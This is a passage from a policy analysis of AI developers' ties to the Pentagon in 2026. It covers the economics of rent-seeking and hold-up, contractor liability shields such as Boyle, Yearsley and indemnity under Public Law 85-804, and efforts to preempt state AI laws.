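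Foreign buyers may worry that an American developer close to the Pentagon will put Washington's interests ahead of theirs, but there is little evidence that they do. An analyst quoted by Fortune in June thought foreign customers might shift toward domestic models, but said Europe had "no real answer" to the American ones. The comments were about export controls, which were applied to Anthropic while it was fighting the Pentagon. A foreign customer who fears American control has reason to worry about every American developer, so C should include only the extra doubt that an alliance creates.

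Dealing with the government also brings administrative burdens. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) reports on a survey of and interviews with decision-makers at AI companies of many sizes. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement rules, which Bowne, a military lawyer, considers among the biggest obstacles. The study predates the present dispute, and what companies tell a researcher about defense work may differ from what they do when a contract becomes controversial.

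Investors used to share this caution. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), venture capitalists long avoided most startups that depended on government because politics and procurement were too unpredictable, but many had dropped this rule in the past few years.

### Why protection can matter more than payment

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies supply votes and money, and politicians supply favorable rules. In one test, Stigler compared American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads, which competed with trucks mainly over short distances, had less business to lose.

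Stigler also explained why an industry may prefer barriers against new competitors over cash subsidies. Subsidies attract more companies, which then share the money. Developers face this problem with the Pentagon's AI budget, since eight suppliers now have classified-network agreements.

However, some protections cover companies whether or not they cooperate. If Congress overrode state AI laws, Anthropic would benefit as much as OpenAI. B should therefore include only what the government can withhold from a company that refuses, such as a contractual promise to pay damages. An industry-wide rule may be worth lobbying for, but it gives no single developer a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

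Competing for favors also uses up part of their value. Gordon Tullock argued this in 1967 by comparing tariffs and monopolies with theft. A burglary only moves property from one person to another, but burglars buy tools and homeowners buy locks, and that spending is a waste for society. Economists now call the pursuit of such transfers rent-seeking, a term Anne Krueger introduced in 1974.

Tullock later modeled the competition as a lottery in which each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If n identical companies compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². With four developers and an exclusive favor worth $500 million, each would spend about $94 million, and together they would spend three-quarters of the prize. Each would expect a net gain of only about $31 million. Using that figure for B in the worked example raises the threshold for q from 0.20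 to about 0.43. Real lobbying isn't a lottery among equals, but a developer that counts the whole prize as its gain will overestimate the value of an alliance.

Stigler describes industry seeking help from the state, but in February 2026 the Pentagon came to Anthropic with a demand. That fits better with Fred McChesney's 1987 work on rent extraction, which pointed out that politicians can also gain by threatening a company with losses and then holding back in return for something. The worked example fits this pattern because the company accepts terms that cost it $400 million to avoid a larger expected loss. The government answers that it wanted control over a lawful military tool, not a private benefit for officials, and that buyers are entitled to insist on terms.

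Oliver Williamson's work on contracts, including *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), explains why hold-up is hard to avoid. Before signing, a buyer can choose among many suppliers. Afterward, each side makes investments that are worth much less outside the relationship. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". Contracts help only partly, because they can't cover every future situation.

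The Pentagon has reduced its exposure to hold-up by adding suppliers. A developer can reduce its own by earning most of its revenue elsewhere, as the leading ones already do. It is harder for a developer to guard against losing protection that depends on officials' goodwill. If it thinks B has only an even chance of lasting, it should count B at half its value, which in the example raises the threshold for q to about 0.33.

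### Patriotism, China and influence

Developers may have motives besides money for allying with the state. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a critical opinion piece, accepts that people in the industry may want both profit and American military superiority, and that these motives are often intertwined. Cases in which a company sacrifices something for a motive are better evidence of that motive than the company's statements.

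A patriotic company would sometimes help the government for free. Anthropic did this with Mythos, committing substantial resources to protecting critical software at no cost to national security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The offer also helped reopen talks with the White House, so it could have been good business. Patriotism doesn't explain why some developers accepted the any-lawful-use clause and one refused, because a person can want to defend the country and still think a model is too unreliable for some weapons.

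Belief in a race with China gives a developer a stronger reason to supply the military quickly, even on poor terms. The race is also a convenient argument against regulation. According to Responsible Statecraft, Meta spent more than $85 million on a campaign whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". At the same time, Meta was publishing advanced models that Chinese companies could download. That looks inconsistent, though Meta could reasonably say that the world would otherwise build on Chinese open models. CNAS recommends supporting American open-weight models, partly to avoid leaving that market to China.

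Some developers may want influence over how the military uses AI. This motive fits Anthropic's behavior fairly well, since it supplied Claude while its restrictions were in force and refused once supplying it meant giving them up. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its agreement and says it kept control of the safety filters. The motive explains Google's choice less well, because Google agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request.

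Anthropic's refusal is the hardest decision to explain by money alone. Hegseth had threatened the company directly, so q was unlikely to be small. If q was 0.5 and the other figures were those in the example, refusing made financial sense only if the alliance would have cost Anthropic more than $1.6 billion. Its executives may have expected Anthropic to win in court, as legal scholars quoted by Semafor did. They also had a moral objection. Including that objection in C could make the inequality fit, but a large enough C would make it fit any refusal. It is more useful to accept that a company may have limits it won't give up for money, and to use the inequality for decisions it is willing to bargain over.

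## Protection from lawsuits

A government that wants to reward one developer without helping its rivals can protect that company from lawsuits over its military work. American law already has several such protections, which courts and Congress created for work on helicopters, river dikes and atomic bombs. Most cover a company only for doing what the government told it to do. Frontier models fit this condition poorly, because developers design them for general use and the military buys them with few changes.

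### When the government approved the design

David Boyle, a Marine copilot, drowned after his helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast during a training exercise. The escape hatch opened outward, as the military's specifications required, and his family argued that it should have opened inward. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) explains that the family couldn't sue the government or the officials who had approved the hatch because both were immune. So Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, and a jury found for him.

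In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the justices held 5–4 that federal law can displace state liability law in such a case. A maker of military equipment has a defense against a claim of defective design if:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The maker warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

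The justices based this defense on the government's own immunity. People can't sue the United States over policy choices that Congress left to officials, such as the choice of a helicopter design. If families could sue the manufacturer over the same design, the company would raise its prices or refuse the work, and the government would end up paying for its decision anyway. The requirement to warn stops a company from protecting itself by hiding dangers it knows about.

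The defense doesn't usually cover a stock product or a feature that the specifications left open. In Justice Antonin Scalia's example, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much cooling it wants. The maker can meet both the contract and a state's safety rules, so it has no excuse for leaving out a safety feature.

A frontier model resembles the air conditioner more than the helicopter. Koesters and Lemons argue in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that every one of Boyle's conditions is harder to meet for AI. Buyers tend to specify what an AI system should accomplish rather than how to build it. The system's output varies, so it can meet a specification only with some probability, and the developer usually understands its failures better than the customer does.

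The requirement to warn may be the easiest for a developer to satisfy. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that sort of warning would help in court. But a warning doesn't make the developer's design the government's. Anthropic could argue that the Pentagon approves a specification each time it approves a new version of Claude. Lower courts have wanted a real review of the design, though, rather than a formal sign-off, and nobody at the Pentagon can review billions of learned numbers the way an engineer reviews a drawing of a hatch.

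### When the contractor followed instructions

An older defense covers services as well as equipment. A construction company built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract, and the redirected current washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's farm. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the company was not liable for the damage, because the government had lawfully authorized the work and the company had only followed its instructions.

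Contractors have often called this protection "derivative sovereign immunity", as if the government's immunity extended to them. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that view. GEO runs a private immigration detention center in Colorado. Detainees sued because GEO made them clean common areas without pay and paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that the government had directed these policies, but the trial judge found no instruction in the contract to adopt them.

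GEO wanted to appeal before trial, which it could have done if Yearsley gave it immunity from trial. All nine justices agreed that it had to wait, because Yearsley lets a contractor argue that it acted lawfully but doesn't excuse it from trial. For an AI developer, having to go through a trial could matter almost as much as the verdict, since a long case would let the other side's lawyers ask for training records and internal messages about safety. Many companies would settle to avoid that.

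Yearsley also gives developers an awkward choice between keeping control of a model and having a stronger case for blaming the government if it causes harm. Google agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks, so it could point to a written request if an adjustment led to harm. OpenAI says it kept control of its filters, which would make it harder to blame the government if they failed.

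### Lawsuits over combat

In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the crew mistook it for a fighter jet. Victims' families sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. Congress bars suits against the government over military combat "in time of war", and the judges read that to include undeclared fighting. They saw little sense in letting the same claims proceed against the weapon's makers.

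Some courts later extended this reasoning to almost anything a contractor did in a combat operation under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed orders. The Supreme Court rejected that extension in April 2026, in a case about a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative employed by a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. He killed five people and left Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, with permanent brain injuries. The Army concluded that Fluor was mainly responsible. Fluor's staff were supposed to keep Nayeb in constant view outside his work site, but he went undetected for nearly an hour, and he had built the bomb with borrowed tools he didn't need for his job.

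In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Hencely could sue. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that any protection for combat would apply only where the conduct was the military's own, and the Army hadn't told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner. He also cited a 2008 notice in which the Pentagon told contractors not to expect the government's immunity to shield them from responsibility for their own actions.

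Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that the Constitution leaves war to the federal government, so state juries shouldn't judge security on a base in a war zone. Fluor would probably defend itself by blaming the military for clearing a former Taliban member to work there, and its lawyers might question commanders under oath. This worry is reasonable and also applies to AI, because a developer accused of causing a bad strike would have a strong reason to blame the officer who approved it.

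Thomas assumed for the sake of argument that contractors get some special protection for combat, but he didn't decide the question, which leaves the Aegis decision in doubt. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were ready to rethink how they price contracts and handle risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) points out that Congress could restore the broader protection by statute, as it did for contractors in atomic weapons tests, or could rule it out.

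### Evidence the government keeps secret

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognized it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after an Air Force plane carrying secret equipment crashed and the widows of three civilians sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and, according to the families, contained no real secrets.

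This privilege can greatly benefit contractors. In 2010 an appeals court voted 6–5 to dismiss a suit by five men who said that a Boeing subsidiary, Jeppesen Dataplan, had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The court thought that, whatever the company had done, the case couldn't proceed without exposing secrets.

Only the government can claim the privilege, however, and it might prefer not to help a developer it is quarreling with. The privilege can also hurt a developer that needs a classified specification to prove its Boyle defense, because it may be unable to show the specification to a judge. A court might dismiss the case for that reason, though.

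### A promise to pay: DuPont and Public Law 85-804

An immunity or defense prevents the injured person from recovering anything from the company. Under an indemnity, the victim can still win damages, which the government pays. An indemnity is also the most reliable protection for the company because it applies no matter who designed the product.

DuPont asked for this protection in 1942, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the company to build and operate reactors to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Its executives weren't sure the process would work, and nobody knew how dangerous it was. They also remembered the Senate hearings of the 1930s, after which critics called DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War. DuPont accepted on condition that the government cover its costs and indemnify it against losses and claims. It took a fee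 of one dollar, gave up the patents and promised to stop this work after the war.

DuPont handed its plant at Hanford, in Washington State, to General Electric in 1946 but remained exposed to lawsuits over it for decades. The plant had released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air, especially in 1945. People living nearby learned the details only in 1986, when the government published about 19,000 pages of records. Thousands of them sued DuPont, General Electric and other contractors, blaming the releases for thyroid disease. An appeals court refused to let the companies use the Boyle defense, because Congress had written a separate compensation scheme for nuclear accidents. The government paid the companies' legal bills, and the last claims were settled in 2015, more than 70 years after DuPont took the job.

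The modern equivalent is Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958. It lets defense agencies sign or change contracts without following the usual contracting laws when that would help national defense. Under an executive order reprinted in the U.S. Code (2014), an indemnity can cover the contractor's own negligence. It can also exceed the money Congress has appropriated, even though officials normally can't promise more than that.

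The indemnity applies only to risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". Under the standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), the contractor must use its insurance first, and the government may take over the defense of a lawsuit. If the contractor's top managers cause harm through willful misconduct, the contractor loses coverage for the government's claims and for damage to the contractor's property. It keeps coverage for claims by injured outsiders, although the agency head must still find any payment just and reasonable.

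The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act* requires the head of the agency to approve the indemnity personally, so a developer would need Hegseth or one of the service secretaries to sign. With approval, the main contractor can extend the same protection to its subcontractors, which would matter for a model that reaches the military through Palantir. The U.S. Code's *National Defense Contracts* chapter applies only during a declared national emergency, but one is nearly always in effect. DFARS's *Indemnification under research and development contracts* (2026) separately allows a similar indemnity for military research, also for unusually hazardous risks.

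A frontier model could qualify for the clause if it helps choose targets, but probably not if it summarizes email. To get the clause, a developer would have to state in writing that its own product is unusually hazardous, which is uncomfortable when it sells nearly the same model to schools. No public document shows that a frontier developer has such a clause, though parts of OpenAI's contract are still secret.

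### Shields for counterterrorism and for compelled work

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after makers of security equipment worried that a single attack could bankrupt them. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to designate its product as an anti-terrorism technology. If the department does, the law limits the company's liability in lawsuits over a terrorist attack to the amount of insurance the department required, and rules out punitive damages. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the company has the Boyle defense, unless it got the certificate by fraud or willful misconduct.

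SAFETY Act protection could suit a model that screens baggage or detects attacks on a power grid. It would do little for a model used in war, because it depends on an act of terrorism, which doesn't include an American airstrike. The Act can also delay an indemnity under Public Law 85-804, because the Pentagon must first consider SAFETY Act designation if the product could qualify.

Section 4557 of Title 50, part of the Defense Production Act, protects people from "damages or penalties" that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Lawyers disagree about how far it covers claims by people the product injures, as well as claims by customers whose deliveries were late.

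This protection did little for the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the military sprayed in Vietnam. The government had used the Act to compel production. Veterans later sued over illnesses, and the companies settled for $180 million in 1984. Two of them asked the government to reimburse their share, arguing in part that they had been following orders. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, reasoning that a defense against liability isn't a promise to repay a company that ends up paying. An appeals court later relied on *Boyle* to dismiss claims by other veterans, but the companies had already paid the $180 million.

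Section 4557 might matter most to a developer if the government ordered the company to retrain a model without safeguards. Harm from the missing safeguards would then result fairly directly from obeying the order. A company that removed the same safeguards under a voluntary contract couldn't use Section 4557 and would have to rely on Boyle, Yearsley or an indemnity.

### One targeting error, two models

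Suppose an analyst asks a model to find the coordinates of a weapons depot described in a report. The model confuses two villages with similar names and returns the location of a clinic. An officer approves a strike there, which kills an American doctor, and her family sues the developer in California.

In one version of the case, the Pentagon bought a general commercial model. In the other, it ordered a modified model that must always give a single location and never answer that it is unsure. The developer warned in writing that this would hide doubtful matches, then built what the contract required.

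| Protection | General commercial model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Boyle | Probably fails, because it is a stock product | Could succeed if the required change caused the error |
| Yearsley | Fails, because nobody ordered the faulty feature | Could succeed on the same facts |
| Combat preemption | Doubtful after *Hencely* | Stronger, but still unsettled |
| State secrets | Only if the government claims it | Same, and more likely to come up |
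| Public Law 85-804 | Only if the contract includes it | Same, but easier to justify |
| SAFETY Act | Doesn't apply to a military strike | Same |
| Section 4557 | Not in an ordinary purchase | Only if an order under the Act required the change |

Building a special military version doesn't by itself protect the developer. If the general model would also have named the clinic with full confidence, the Pentagon's change didn't cause the death, and the company has no more protection than it would with the stock product. To check, someone would have to run both models on the same prompt, which is probably classified.

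An accuracy requirement wouldn't solve the problem either. If the contract allows a 2 percent error rate, a system that makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 matches still conforms, and the developer could easily prove it. But an error rate is a performance target, like an air conditioner's cooling capacity, and leaves the design to the developer.

The combat argument is the hardest to predict. The military plainly made the decision to strike, as in the *Vincennes* case, but the family would say they are suing over the confusion of the villages, which happened before any officer decided to strike. The developer could also argue that the officer should have checked, a defense that needs no special law.

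### Immunity after the fact: the telephone companies and Qwest

Congress can also protect companies after they have helped. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without warrants, and telephone companies gave it access. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits, the best known against AT&T. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described a secret room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic. In July 2006, federal judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the AT&T case on state secrets grounds.

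Federal wiretap law allows damages of $10,000 per person, so a million successful plaintiffs could have won $10 billion from the companies. The Bush administration asked Congress to end the suits, and Congress did so in July 2008 as part of the FISA Amendments Act, which passed the Senate 69–28.

Under the Act, a judge had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified one of several facts and substantial evidence supported the certification. One was that the company had received a written assurance that the president had authorized the program and that officials had determined it was lawful. Another was that the company hadn't helped. The attorney general could file the details in secret, so the public didn't learn what each company had done. Walker dismissed the suits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the law in 2011.

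Supporters argued that the companies had acted in good faith in an emergency, and that punishing them would make others hesitate the next time. Opponents answered that federal law already protected a company that had a court order or a proper certification from the attorney general. Retroactive immunity was therefore most useful to companies that had helped without either. These companies had lawyers who knew the rules. The opponents seem to have the better argument about fairness to customers, though a company that receives a written assurance from the White House weeks after a massive attack is in a hard position.

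Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said through his lawyer in 2006 that he had turned down the request because the government had no warrant. In court papers made public in 2007, he also said the agency had withheld lucrative contracts after he rejected a request at a meeting in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks.

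No court found that the agency had retaliated. Nacchio had a strong reason to claim that it had. Prosecutors had charged him with selling stock when he knew Qwest was in trouble, and he wanted to show that he had expected secret government contracts. The judge kept most of the classified evidence out of the trial. A jury convicted him on 19 counts in 2007, and he went to prison. His account may still be true, but it is much weaker evidence of punishment for refusing than the court record in Anthropic's case.

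The telephone companies' experience suggests that AI developers may get legal protection if the government needs them and many companies face similar lawsuits, but they can't count on it. For more than two years, AT&T faced claims that could have cost it billions, and the outcome depended on votes in Congress.

### What stays exposed

None of these protections covers a developer's ordinary business. A family that blames a chatbot for a relative's suicide can sue whether or not the army uses the same model. Developers would have to defend such suits like any other company, though some proposals would limit their liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), for example, proposes relief from some claims in exchange for private safety certification. Authors can also sue over training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to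 settle one such case, more than seven times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. When a contractor infringes a patent or copyright with the government's authorization, the owner must sue the government instead under a separate statute, but this applies only to work done for the government.

Government contracts also create risks. Koesters and Lemons warn that a developer that overstates its model's accuracy, or the role of human reviewers, could face a suit under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Former employees can bring these cases and share in the proceeds. None of the protections for suppliers would help much, because the government would be the victim.

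Foreign victims have lost one way to sue in American courts. In 2024 a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three men tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. They had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that this statute doesn't let courts create new claims for modern human rights abuses, and in August an appeals court threw out the CACI verdict, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). Relatives of the children killed at Minab would face the same obstacle if they sued a supplier in an American court.

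But a foreign court doesn't have to apply Boyle or Yearsley. A judgment from Iran would have little effect on a company with no property there, but the leading developers have offices and customers across Europe. In its 2008 notice, the Pentagon told contractors to research the laws of the countries where they would work. An indemnity is more useful abroad than a defense that only American judges recognize, because it could cover a foreign judgment if the contract is written broadly enough.

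These protections also mostly don't cover criminal liability. Boyle and Yearsley deal with claims for damages, and an indemnity can't keep an executive out of prison. Section 4557 mentions penalties, but only for acts that result from obeying an order, and it doesn't bind foreign prosecutors.

### Should the government indemnify wartime suppliers?

The case for indemnity is strong when the government wants something dangerous that private insurers won't cover, and many insurance policies exclude war. A supplier that can't insure itself has to refuse the work, raise its price or risk its whole business on one contract, and small companies are the least able to take that risk. The government also decides how to use the weapon, so it seems fair for taxpayers to bear the cost. Victims may do better too, since the Treasury can pay a judgment that would bankrupt a startup.

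Critics reply that a company takes less care when someone else pays for its mistakes. Suppose a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The test prevents $5 million in expected losses, so a developer that bears the full loss should run it. With a full indemnity, the developer saves nothing by testing. If it shares the loss with the government, the test pays for itself only if the developer bears more than 40 percent. A small deductible wouldn't be enough, so the government would have to require the test in the contract.

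The Federal Acquisition Regulation addresses this danger by forbidding officials to use Public Law 85-804 in a way that "encourages carelessness and laxity". The rule is sensible, but it works only if officials can tell whether a developer has been careless, and for frontier models they often have to rely on the developer's own account.

Liability can improve only the decisions a developer controls. Making Anthropic pay for an analyst's misuse of Claude Gov wouldn't have prevented it, because the company couldn't see it happening. An indemnity that covers the military's use of a model, but not known flaws the developer didn't disclose, would address much of the criticism. Public Law 85-804 doesn't itself make that distinction, but officials could define the hazardous risk narrowly in the contract.

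DuPont's record supports both sides. Its engineers built the first Hanford reactor with about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and when the reactor unexpectedly lost power in September 1944, the extra channels saved the project. The company was careful about whether the plant worked, even with the government covering its losses, but less careful about the iodine releases. The Army's hurry to get plutonium probably explains the releases better than the indemnity does, but the neighbors couldn't sue over a danger that both the Army and the company kept secret.

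## Protection from regulation

Legal protections for contractors cover military work, but developers earn most of their money from businesses and consumers. Looser regulation would help them in those markets too. Developers have asked for it partly on national security grounds, and the Trump administration largely agrees. Even so, by late November 2026 Congress hadn't passed a law overriding state AI rules.

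### OpenAI's proposed trade

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI suggested that companies voluntarily let the federal government examine their models. In return, according to Insurance Journal, the government could offer "liability protections including preemption from state based regulations" on the security of frontier models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that escaping "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive to participate.

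Replacing state rules with federal review has some merit. Federal experts with access to secret intelligence can probably judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon better than most state agencies can. One capable examiner is also easier to deal with than 50. But if a company could release a model even after a bad review, the public would have given up an enforceable state rule for nonbinding advice.

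OpenAI offered safety testing in return for preemption of state laws, so its proposal isn't evidence of a deal over weapons. Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of models days before Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) came out on June 4. The testing half of the trade is therefore in place, but developers still don't have preemption.

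### Preemption by executive order

Congress can override state law, but a president can't do so alone, and an agency needs authority from Congress to do so. Republicans therefore tried Congress first, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a second attempt. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed it. According to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, Republican Senator Josh Hawley hinted that industry lobbying had revived the idea.

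Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the government's reasons. It describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that 50 sets of rules are hardest on start-ups. It also objects that some state laws could force models to give false answers. Trump told officials to do several things:

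- The attorney general had 30 days to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
- Two regulators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission, would consider whether federal rules displace state ones.
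- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress. They couldn't propose overriding state laws on child safety, most data center rules or states' own use of AI.

The attorney general announced the task force on January 9 in the Justice Department memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeats the order's national security language.

Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's AI Act was the only state law that Trump's order singled out. The act banned "algorithmic discrimination", for example by hiring software that disadvantages one race. xAI sued to block it, and on April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Three weeks later, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement that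 relies mostly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's criticism that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

Federal pressure probably contributed to that result, though Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025 because of their own doubts. xAI has had less success against California. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that a judge refused to suspend the state's law on disclosing training data, and that xAI appealed.

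On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement's reasoning, federal law would displace a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind judges, so the theory will matter only if a court accepts it.

### Congress and the states in 2026

Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite it. On July 6, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It takes effect on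 January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiations. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says those negotiations had "heavy industry influence". The technology lobby also fought the Illinois law, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it. OpenAI now supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the three state laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement. The complaint about 50 conflicting regimes is therefore stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety law.

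Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace or limit state rules:

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do to state law | What it would put in place |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | Override much of it | A "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft (March) | Replace it with "one federal rulebook" | A duty of care for developers and protections for minors |
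| Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft (June) | Override parts of it for three years | Federal oversight of frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties in the same areas |

Preempting state AI laws doesn't always reduce regulation overall. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that Blackburn's draft would also repeal the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what users post. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* worried that Congress would replace state minimum standards with a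 federal maximum.

Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says its requirements would depend on a developer's size. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep stricter rules. If federal law required an audit every two years, for instance, Illinois could still require one every year. As Broadband Breakfast notes, Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes floor preemption more likely there. Developers that mainly want a single national rulebook would gain little from it.

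### A shield against catastrophe claims

OpenAI also sought protection at the state level by backing Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Cutinello describes as an OpenAI initiative. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or someone using a model to create a biological weapon. Quartz (2026) adds that the bill covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing, which includes all the leading developers' models. A company would lose protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or if it hadn't published a safety plan and a transparency report.

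Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic supported a rival, Senate Bill 3261, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for some harms to children. OpenAI said its preferred approach reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. The law professor Gabriel Weil called the bill OpenAISupported "pretty indefensible", because a company would get near-total protection from extreme claims in return for very little. Weil has helped legislators write bills that increase developers' liability, but his objection seems right, because a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing to the victims of the worst accidents.

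One clause of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) linked this protection to the federal government. The bill would have treated a developer as meeting the publication requirements if it signed a qualifying agreement with a federal agency or committed to follow the European Union's safety requirements. The clause was about safety agreements, and nothing in the bill's synopsis suggests that a weapons contract would count. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to a committee, where it stalled.

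### Does regulation help China?

Developers and officials both argue that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI. OpenAI applied this argument to copyright in its March 2025 proposal, warning that "the race for AI is effectively over" if only Chinese companies can train freely on existing works. Meta used it in the advertising campaign described earlier, and Trump gave it as a reason for his preemption order. Those who make the argument have to persuade each legislature, agency and court separately.

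The national security argument against regulation is strongest against rules that delay a release. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones and a mandatory review takes three months. If Chinese developers keep working at the same pace, the review cuts the lead in half and the military gets its newest tools later, which would be a serious disadvantage in a war.

The state laws passed so far require things like annual audits and incident reports, which take staff time but don't stop a company from releasing a model. Some rules may even help protect the American lead. California, for example, makes large developers explain how they secure unreleased model weights. China has also required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, mainly to control political content. Chinese developers may not face equally strict safety standards, but these rules haven't stopped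 them from staying close to the frontier.

### Exemptions for national security work

Legislators often exempt military or classified work from AI rules, usually because defense agencies ask them to or because they want to avoid a conflict with federal authority. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. California's frontier law lets developers redact the safety documents they publish to protect national security, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The White House's rules on how civilian agencies use AI also exclude national security systems.

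There is a good reason for these exemptions, since publishing the results of a classified test could show an enemy how to defeat a weapon. They mostly cover a particular use or document, so Anthropic would still have to follow California's law for the Claude it sells to businesses. The risk comes from selling close variants of one model to both the government and businesses. If classified testing revealed a flaw in Claude Gov that the commercial version shared, secrecy could keep ordinary customers from learning about it. There is no public example of this, though secrecy would make one hard to find.

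### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

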